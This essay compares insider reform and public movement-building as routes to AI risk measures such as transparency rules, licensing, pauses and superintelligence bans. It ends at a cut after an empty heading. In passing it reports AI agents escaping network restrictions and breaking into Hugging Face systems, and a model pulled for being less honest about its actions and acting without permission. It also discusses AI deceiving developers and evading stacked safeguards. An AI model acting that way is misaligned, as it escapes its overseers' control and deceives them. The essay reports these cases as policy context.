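# Reform and movement-building as strategies for winning AI risk measures

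## The two routes and the measures they seek

AI risk measures are laws, rules, treaties and binding commitments that governments and companies adopt to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The mildest require companies to publish information about their systems. The most far-reaching would ban anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Many supporters of these measures worry most about catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human interests.

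Supporters of AI risk measures disagree about how to get them adopted. Reform, or the inside game, means seeking step-by-step measures through existing institutions by briefing legislators, drafting clauses, lobbying, or taking jobs in government and AI companies. Movement-building, or the outside game, means recruiting and organising members of the public to put lasting pressure on decision makers.

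A conference at the European Parliament in Brussels in February 2026 shows where the two routes diverge. It was organized by PauseAI, a federation of mostly volunteer groups that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned the members present that the world was heading for a loss of control. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member, agreed with the campaigners. She then asked them for more public support, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* by da Rui and Fournes, both leaders of PauseAI. They conclude that PauseAI's case had persuaded her but that she lacked voters who would back her if she acted on it.

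Someone on the reform route could call the same meeting a success. Several members accepted that the danger was real, and PauseAI's account from the time, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, quotes Bricmont as saying that momentum was building towards a moratorium. On that reading, the next step is to draft a text and hold more meetings. One conversation cannot settle which reading is right, and da Rui and Fournes retold it in a post that asked for donations to build a movement. Some legislators do hear from voters about AI. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Politico in 2026 that AI was consistently among the top issues his voters raised, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

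### Salience and constituency

Salience is how much an issue matters to the public compared with other issues, as distinct from which side people take. A late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, illustrates the difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

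AP-NORC also asked registered voters what the next Congress's highest priorities should be. Boston 25 News reported in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* that about 8 in 10 chose lowering the cost of living, 7 in 10 chose ending the war with Iran, and 4 in 10 chose new laws on AI, which tied with investigating the Trump administration. Opinion on AI is lopsided, but the issue is only a middling priority for voters, so a candidate who wants votes will talk about prices.

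Opponents of data centres, the large computing sites that run AI, have become a constituency, meaning a body of voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue at an election. American communities voted on about 45 data-centre measures in the November 2026 midterms and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to a tally Landes cites in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. County officials can tell from those results how far approving a new site would lose them votes. Landes adds that utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure drove most of these votes, and warns against treating them as votes on superintelligence.

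Politicians also have to judge whether apparent public feeling is real. In astroturfing, an interested party organises or pays for a campaign that no constituency supports and presents it as spontaneous.

### How much to ask for and how hard to push

Campaigns differ in how ambitious their demands are and, separately, in how confrontational their tactics are, so insiders can ask for a lot and protesters can ask for little. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes an experiment that varied demands and tactics independently. Participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all human use of animals. The group either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks. The experiment paired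 each aim with each set of tactics, which gave four versions of the group.

The radical flank effect is the change, positive or negative, that a movement's more radical group causes in support for its moderate groups, which use conventional, lawful tactics. In one set of experiments, radical tactics produced this effect and radical aims mostly did not, which is a good reason to rate tactics and aims separately. The British group Insulate Britain, for example, used radical tactics for an ordinary aim when it blocked major roads to demand home insulation.

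Five organisations give an idea of the spread in the AI field.

ControlAI seeks a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, one of the most sweeping demands, by the most conventional means, briefing lawmakers and their staff. It says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In March 2026, ControlAI (2026) put the total across all the countries where it works at 279 lawmakers, along with more than 90 US congressional offices.

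CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, works even less publicly. It estimates in *The invisible side of AI governance* that 70% of its work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. Its best-known public demand, which falls in the middle of the range of measures, is the 2025 call it helped launch for governments to agree on "red lines", international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI.

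Food & Water Watch, an established American environmental group, combines a sweeping demand with a mild public tactic. In its petition *Congress*, it asks supporters to press their representatives to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill now before both chambers.

PauseAI wants a global halt. Its volunteers march, hand out flyers and write to politicians, and it does not allow members to break the law, Transformer reported in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in November 2025. Pull The Plug, a British group that began in January 2026 and has about 300 members, joined PauseAI in a London march for a pause. It also uses disruptive protest, which, unlike a permitted march, interrupts normal activity or breaks the law. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes the group's members bursting into a hotel function room in London to shout down a technology industry dinner.

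ControlAI and PauseAI make similar demands but work very differently. The two routes still overlap in practice. PauseAI tells its volunteers that any of them can become an amateur lobbyist, and ControlAI has run public campaigns alongside its briefings.

### The measures, from weakest to strongest

The order below is rough. A strict licensing law could bind companies harder than a pause of a few months.

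1. Transparency and incident reporting. Companies would have to publish how they test their systems and report dangerous failures to an authority. In September 2026 Africanews, in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), noted that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models; a reporting law would turn such disclosure from a choice into a duty. This is the cheapest kind of measure politically. It needs officials who understand the subject and a legislature that does not much mind. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists conditions under which experts tend to persuade governments, and two of them are access to decision makers and an early, technocratic stage of policy. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had both when they championed the transparency and testing requirements that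 entered the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

2. Testing before release. Specialists would probe a new model for dangerous abilities before the public could use it, partly by red-teaming, which means attacking the system on purpose to find its failures. The UK's AI Security Institute already evaluates models and has hired staff from leading companies to do it. Voluntary testing needs public money and the companies' goodwill. A rule that a failed test stops a release needs more than that, because officials must be willing to hold up a valuable product and defend the delay.

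3. Licensing. A company would need a government's permission before it trained or released a powerful model, so the burden of proof would shift to the developer. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, as The Standard, in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, reported. American supporters therefore need either a change of mind in the White House or a Congress strong enough to overrule it. They also face organised money. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups with backers from the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million.

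4. A pause. This is a halt to training more powerful AI systems until agreed safety conditions are met. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act contains a national version. It would stop work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and its safety rules in place. PauseAI wants an international version, on the ground that no company or country will stop while its rivals continue. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* names two ways to get one: a treaty, or a stoppage in the chip supply chain, where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML each hold a near-monopoly on one stage. Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major powers, a technical plan ready to use, and the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action. They believe a movement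 can help with the mandate, the political will and the response to a crisis, and they leave the rest mostly to experts and policy organisations.

5. A ban on superintelligence by treaty. A pause ends when its conditions are met, whereas a ban stays until lawmakers repeal it. The American bill would also enact a ban, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches, but it would bind only one country. For a worldwide ban the United States and China would both have to agree and accept checks on each other. A group of Canadian MPs and senators from several parties has asked Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime of this kind, in a text that AI Governance Tracker lists as *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposed a draft agreement in May 2026 on the model of the 1968 nuclear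 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Reformers and movement-builders disagree about whether the strongest measures need mass public support. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency, but they argue that companies and governments have far more to gain from continuing with AI than they did in those cases. A reformer can accept the point about incentives and still think agreement among a few governments would be enough.

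### How the field came to use both routes

For its first decade, the campaign for safer AI consisted mostly of experts talking to other experts. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 produced an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed another letter, on autonomous weapons, which began circulating that July. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand people signed. Employees started the first big confrontation in April 2018, when about 3,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. In June the company said it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes to a shared professional culture and to the scarcity of people with AI skills, whom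 companies needed to keep, and gives voters little part in his explanation. He also expected the experts' influence to shrink as the subject became more political.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had helped organise both conferences, took the argument to the wider public in March 2023. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but none did. In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI, which began as an online chat server. The reform route had its most successful period at about the same time, with an American executive order in October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, followed by the British institute and then the EU's Act.

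Public campaigning was tiny in early 2025 but grew during the year. In *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, written for Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described the response from civil society as small, concentrated in rich countries and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. By the autumn a few activists had gone on hunger strike, and ControlAI was briefing Congress. Miller (2026) recalls in *One Year of PauseAI UK* that the largest PauseAI protest in Britain up to the middle of 2025 had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched in London, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

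Growth elsewhere has been less steady. In San Francisco, hundreds gathered outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). A march in September drew dozens. About 150 people rallied on 14 November for a treaty between the United States and China, and the organisers had announced rallies in some 20 cities (Enikos, *Stop The AI Race*).

Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI have risen sharply after bad news about AI. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got past their network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week. They reached 681 in the week when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the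 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which remains in committee. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari urged the party to make a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence its top priorities from the first day.

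## The case for working inside institutions

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, still expects a strong AI bill to struggle. Most bills need 60 Senate votes, which he thinks a strong bill could probably get. But President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin would therefore begin with measures that members of both parties already like. He is fairly confident that Congress could make AI companies protect their models from theft by the Chinese government, and less sure about whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting.

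Reformers tend to think this way, and they expect each success to make the next one easier.

### A small number of decision makers

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of CeSIA, published a long defence of this approach, *The invisible side of AI governance*, in July 2026. He argues that in France, the people who matter for AI policy are in the executive. The president's office sets the general direction, and the prime minister's office and a few ministries decide matters such as what the French AI safety institute works on. Segerie would rather talk to the two or three relevant people there than try to win over the whole parliament. He accepts that ControlAI's briefings make more sense in Britain than they would in France, because British prime ministers come from Parliament and ordinary MPs can force a government to act.

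International bodies such as the G7 have no parliament to persuade. Officials also decide how hard to enforce a law once it has passed. The effect of the EU's AI Act will depend on whether the European Commission is willing to fine companies. The Act does not cover AI systems that companies use only internally.

In a follow-up the same month, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) estimates that the people who matter worldwide are roughly 100 who set the direction and about 1,000 around them, such as staffers, cabinet advisers and leading journalists. He estimates that most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This is his impression from two years of meetings, and he tells readers to discount it because he runs an organisation that does this kind of work.

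Others have also found that officials know little about the technology. In December 2024, the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, met with at least five congressional offices that did not know existing whistleblower laws leave out AI developers. In 2025, a congressional office manager asked him for material explaining what a data centre is.

CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader's broader count found that about 7% raised some form of loss of control. Even on that count, an organisation that raises the subject stands out. Companies already have plenty of access, so if safety groups stay away, officials will hear mostly from industry. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings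 about AI in 2023, according to a count Segerie cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

### What private advice can do

When Segerie began working on policy, he arrived at meetings with a prepared message and delivered it regardless of what the official wanted to discuss, an approach he calls the bazooka. He thinks it is fine in a parliament with hundreds of members, where one bad meeting does little harm, but risky in an executive, where the three or four people who matter all know each other. He now starts by finding out what the official is working on, then sends a short note about it or introduces them to someone useful. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to catastrophic risk, and by then they trust him.

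Much of this advice is about political safety. Segerie often tells officials in memos that they can back a measure without risk because another government document already uses the same wording. For the same reason, CeSIA shows advisers a poll in which French respondents supported red lines for AI by nine to one.

Small changes to a text can also change what it covers. A UNESCO working group's draft report on red lines dealt with harmful uses of AI but left out dangerous behaviour by AI systems themselves, so loss of control was largely missing. CeSIA objected, wrote a section on behaviour and got it into the draft. It also helped to add questions about whistleblowers and unacceptable risks to the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that AI companies answer publicly. A march would not have helped, because hardly anyone outside the process knew that the drafts existed.

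### The difficulty of proving credit

Segerie predicts that about 90% of the policy work done in government administrations is largely invisible. He gives no count to support this, and one would be hard to make. He lists achievements and asks who was behind them, including who convinced Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, that AI was dangerous, but in many cases he does not know. After readers objected, he edited the essay to say that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of these achievements.

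One commenter, who also works on AI policy in France, doubted that even the results Segerie partly credited to CeSIA came from its work. The commenter also argued that outsiders cannot criticise bad advice given in private, that a group giving such advice could spoil relations with the few officials who matter without finding out, and that a trusted adviser has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie replied that he claims only results that outsiders can check or soon will be able to, such as the UNESCO section and the Hiroshima questions.

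A colleague raised a different objection, that public pressure may have made officials willing to listen. Segerie partly agrees, but points out that someone still had to talk to them.

He judges his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks this is a poor measure because officials quote language they already find acceptable. A high count might mean that the adviser has adapted to the government, and a list of citations cannot answer that objection. The UNESCO example is stronger evidence because the subject was missing until CeSIA added it.

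### How small measures might grow

Reformers also value modest laws because later governments can build on them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act have similar requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. A state with such a law needs officials who can understand what companies publish. If the legislature later wants a stricter rule, it can amend the law and give the work to people who already know the subject.

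Whether small measures add up to enough protection depends on how they fail. Many reformers favour defence in depth, which means stacking imperfect safeguards such as testing, audits, incident reporting and legal liability. Suppose five safeguards each miss one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, all five will miss only one event in 100,000. But a very capable AI system might use the same skill, such as long-term planning, to get past all five. The failure rate would then stay near one in ten, hardly better than with a single safeguard.

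Segerie suspects that this explains much of the disagreement between insiders and outsiders. He is unsure how independent the technical safeguards are, but he is more hopeful about audits, release rules and liability because they fail for different reasons. He also thinks an extra safeguard might catch an AI system misbehaving and give politicians evidence to act on.

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

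Reformers have tried the same step-by-step approach with companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before its models gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The next month, people in AI safety argued about whether such policies would lead to a general pause or replace one.

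Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Under his plan, companies would promise to stop scaling up their models when tests showed particular abilities, and to resume only after meeting safety targets. Governments would then turn the promises into law. He expected this to be easier once most companies had signed up, because officials would only have to deal with the few that had not. While models were still weak, testing for dangerous abilities would be enough. Later, a company would have to understand a model well enough to rule out that it was deceiving its developers before scaling further.

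Hubinger thought the calls for a pause were too vague to act on. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies to adopt that condition. He also thought companies would find it easier to give up possible future profits than present ones. He expected early wins to bring more influence, and quoted a finding that American presidents gain power when they get laws through Congress.

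Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was more hesitant. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built transformative AI soon on the existing path. But he feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause. Some countries might stop while others carried on, or a ban on large training runs might let companies improve their models in other ways and then race ahead when the ban ended.

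Karnofsky supported scaling policies because people who thought the danger was small or distant could still agree that companies should stop under certain conditions. He said regulation would also be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

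Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused people in AI safety of hiding their beliefs. They wrote that many privately wanted progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly praised scaling policies because these seemed achievable, which made people who wanted a stop look like a small minority. They added that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to make a moratorium sound extreme. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that the policies left out basic parts of risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. He suggested renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

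One reader replied to Leahy and Alfour that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. Paul Christiano, a researcher who had promoted scaling policies and whom Leahy and Alfour criticised by name, did say openly in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were not enough and were no substitute for regulation.

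### What became of the commitments

According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and the laws in California and New York and the EU's code later drew on the same ideas. So the early stages of Hubinger's plan happened, but in a weaker form. The laws make companies publish plans for managing risk without requiring them to stop at a set threshold.

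Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. On 24 February 2026 the company released a third version of its policy, which replaced hard commitments with public goals and regular risk reports. It said it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower studies of whether they could help someone make a weapon gave unclear results. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone.

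In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any company's safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky, who had moved to Anthropic, had pressed for the policy change for about a year. He argued that a company pausing alone would do little good while its rivals continued. He also thought the old rule pressured staff to find that a model was below the threshold, because any other finding could badly damage the company.

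Anthropic has met at least one of the new goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in October 2026, almost three months early.

OpenAI has stopped some of its work. In October 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and carried out tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A week earlier, the company had said it was pausing training on its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described such pauses as part of how the company paces development.

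These decisions are close to what Hubinger hoped for, except that OpenAI chose when to stop and can choose when to resume. The critics were right that voluntary promises are weak, since Anthropic dropped its own before the most demanding requirements took effect. It is harder to say whether the policies delayed stricter laws, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them.

### Cover for companies, and softened beliefs

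Transformer reported that critics of the reform route also worry about "safetywashing", in which a company employs safety researchers and uses their work to look responsible while building ever more powerful models. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told the magazine that some people in AI safety still see certain companies as the good guys, although all of them are in the same race.

Companies also like the gradual approach. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to adopt safeguards that already had wide agreement and strengthen them as AI improves. Reformers recommend much the same approach. It suits OpenAI because rules that companies already accept are unlikely to burden them much.

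But safety staff have gained from working at these companies, including a significant share of computing power for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Some have also put public pressure on their employers, which is hard to describe as giving them cover. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

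Insiders may also soften their views, and Segerie admits doing so. CeSIA once removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. He also describes how about ten organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. It named no specific risk because they feared that officials would otherwise dismiss it. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own.

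Segerie still thinks holding back at a first meeting can make sense, especially when a recommendation is worth adopting for other reasons. An organisation can also invite someone blunter to speak at its events. But an official who adopts a recommendation without understanding why will not be able to defend it when it becomes inconvenient. Speaking plainly has probably become less risky since 2023. ControlAI briefs legislators frankly. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Hubinger agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone.

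Insiders can also lose their gains when a government changes, as they did when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order. Segerie concedes that access to ministers' advisers most likely ends on election day, and that work with parliaments and the public is slower but lasts longer. He also says much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait if the United States refuses to cooperate until 2028. Reformers can partly protect their gains by putting measures into law, which is harder to undo than an executive order, although the EU has already delayed parts of its AI Act.

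### Researchers and advocates

If access to decision makers matters so much, the field has hired too few advocates relative to researchers. In a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the director of the Center for AI Policy counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

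He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people mainly by job title. A "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, for example, and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, people working on technical alignment, and the staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He also left out British organisations, which employ many researchers whose work bears on American policy.

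Some researchers also talk to officials, so he allowed for that. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

He argued that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates can use it. Similarly, a surveyor is much more useful to a building crew of 1,000 than to a crew of two.

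The count is approximate. He relied on quick judgments about who worked on AI governance and did not publish the list of names. He also had a stake in the result, because most of the big AI safety funders had turned down his group. He left out its ten staff, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The figure also predates the growth in campaigning in late 2025 and 2026.

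Funders have reasons to prefer research to advocacy. A bad paper usually wastes only the time spent on it, whereas bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are flawed. He would like at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three.

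## The case for building a movement

Supporters of movement-building think that additional advocates would keep meeting officials who agree with them but do nothing. Da Rui and Fournes describe AI safety as a field with plenty of briefings and policy proposals but almost no demand for them from voters. In their hypothetical example, an expert gives a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on AI. The member is mostly convinced, but acting on the briefing would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting for investment. None of her voters has raised the subject, so she goes back to the issues they write to her about.

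Then they imagine that her voters have spent the previous six months telling her they care about AI. When the expert gives the same briefing, she can now act on it and defend the decision to her colleagues. They think Saskia Bricmont's request in Brussels showed the need for this.

### Why agreement may not be enough

Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. If a manager holds the same shares as everyone else and they fall, she can blame the market, and most of her clients will stay. If she loses money on an unusual bet, they leave. Managers therefore have a reason to copy each other even when they think the others are wrong. A politician who warns about superintelligence before her colleagues do takes a similar risk, which becomes much smaller once many respectable people are openly worried.

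A reader from CeSIA offered a counterexample. In June 2026 the US government temporarily banned Fable, an Anthropic model, although no visible constituency had asked it to. Fournes conceded that officials sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that they will not agree to a lasting international pause without one, because a pause would cost a powerful industry money and limit governments that want to lead the world in AI. He added that one president can undo another's overnight decision just as quickly. This narrower claim is easier to believe, but it also helps the reformers, because it means they can keep seeking incident reporting or testing rules without waiting for a movement.

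Campaign money can also create incentives. Political action committees (PACs), which raise money to spend on American elections, can reward or punish candidates over AI even if they have hardly any members. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that PACs favouring AI safety had become a major source of funding, while the industry-backed Leading the Future had declared no new donations in the previous quarter.

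Da Rui and Fournes think a movement can help with some of the conditions for an international pause. Political will in several major powers is probably the hardest of these for PauseAI to create, because companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI, but PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia and PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

One reader gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if it started with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that their country trades heavily with China and gets on fairly well with the United States. They also thought countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia and Singapore, could propose terms that neither side would see as surrender. Nobody in the exchange had evidence for how much difference this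 would make.

### Holly Elmore's case in 2023

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued for public campaigning in 2023, when PauseAI was a few months old. She thought people in AI safety were using only half of the available tactics. They had relied on research, policy advice and jobs at AI companies because the public thought AI risk was science fiction, but ChatGPT had changed the public's view. Elmore took the word "pause" from the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter and was inspired by the polls that followed, in which many Americans agreed with the idea. She wanted a pause that would last until it was safe to continue, which the letter had not called for.

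Elmore argued that "pause" suited a public campaign because it was short and hard to misread. "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, and alignment takes a long time to explain. A pause would also shift the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show their systems were safe before building them. She expected insiders to benefit too, because companies worried about their reputation would have more reason to let independent testers examine their models.

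Even a slow bureaucracy could help. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and in 2023 some experts thought catastrophe could be five years away.

Elmore worried most that AI risk would become a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump saying he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents turning against the idea overnight. She also discussed hardware overhang, the risk that if a pause limited computing power while researchers kept finding better algorithms, the first large training run afterwards might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. She thought governments could reduce this risk by raising the limit gradually, on a schedule.

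The demand for a pause has become much more respectable since then. A bill before Congress includes it, and by September 2026 Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to "pace the frontier" of AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. AI has also become more partisan, but the parties have taken the opposite sides from those Elmore feared. Democrats have led the calls for a pause in Congress, while Trump said in the autumn that he wanted AI companies to "self-police", Formosa Deportiva reported.

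Elmore's remedy for partisanship was a broad coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has assembled one on paper. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside ControlAI and PauseAI. Unions already have members and local branches, while PauseAI has had to build both from nothing. But people joined unions for other reasons, so a politician cannot tell from the list how many members would base their vote on AI.

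### What makes politicians take notice

Da Rui and Fournes take their account of political pressure from the sociologist Charles Tilly. He argued that leaders take a movement seriously when its supporters appear worthy of a hearing, united in what they want, numerous, and committed enough to go to some trouble for it.

PauseAI has designed much of its work around these qualities. It makes a single demand and keeps its marches peaceful and mainstream in tone. Supporters can use a tool called Activoice to send personalised emails to their representatives in under a minute. Some people worry that a flood of clumsy emails would embarrass the cause. Da Rui and Fournes reply that experts make the argument, while the emails show that voters care. They rely on seasoned volunteers to make a more confident case to politicians in person. An email that takes a minute is better evidence of numbers than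 of commitment, so the meetings probably matter more than the paper suggests.

Protest turnout is still low. Even Pull the Plug claimed only 500 people over the whole day of the London march in February 2026, and Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. People are reluctant to join small protests, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is collecting names for a march on Washington that it will hold only if 100,000 people sign up.

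Unity within the movement has been harder to show. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the citizens' assembly after the London march, people who had joined because of present-day harms came to support a pause. An attendee replied that nobody seemed to have changed their mind. Each table had listed its worries, and the organisers had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began.

PauseAI and PauseAI US also split bitterly in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the public is unlikely to know which is which. One critic complained that Elmore makes personal attacks on people in AI safety who deal with AI companies, and said he would not donate to PauseAI while it shared a name with her group, PauseAI US. An employee of PauseAI US defended her for telling people that working at those companies is wrong.

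A movement's supporters also need to resemble the voters a politician answers to. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the protesters at a San Francisco protest in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Some of their signs would have made sense only to people who follow AI closely. To look more established, PauseAI's German chapter got 152 professors to sign a public statement in favour of red lines.

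### Recruiting and training volunteers

Campaigners distinguish between mobilising and organising. Mobilising means getting many people to do one thing, such as signing a petition or joining a march. Organising means teaching them to run campaigns and train others, so that the group can keep growing without hiring more staff. Da Rui and Fournes cite the political scientist Hahrie Han for the claim that organising builds deeper and longer-lasting power. They also point to Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement by organising.

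In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps local people plan their first event, travels to their city and joins them in handing out flyers. The new group then takes part in a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter tries to keep it going if its leader leaves. A volunteer in Australia who had no such help said they spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician and then did badly in the meeting. New recruits there now get sample emails and can bring someone experienced to meetings.

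PauseAI's recruitment draws on the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. McAdam found that applicants who went and applicants who withdrew both believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising. In later work with Ronnelle Paulsen, he found that a personal tie helps when joining fits the way someone already sees themselves. For example, a worried parent may join with other parents but hesitate if colleagues find the subject embarrassing. PauseAI hopes its local groups will make it seem normal to worry about AI.

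Some of the movement's keenest recruits joined without knowing anyone in it. One software developer joined PauseAI after watching a video of a talk, attended its training weekend in Brussels, and quit his job to volunteer full time. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after a summer of alarming news and soon helped disrupt the London technology dinner, Formosa Deportiva reported. These cases are compatible with McAdam's account, which explains which believers follow through. They suggest that frightening news can attract recruits, and that groups then need to introduce them to each other quickly.

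### Using a sudden surge

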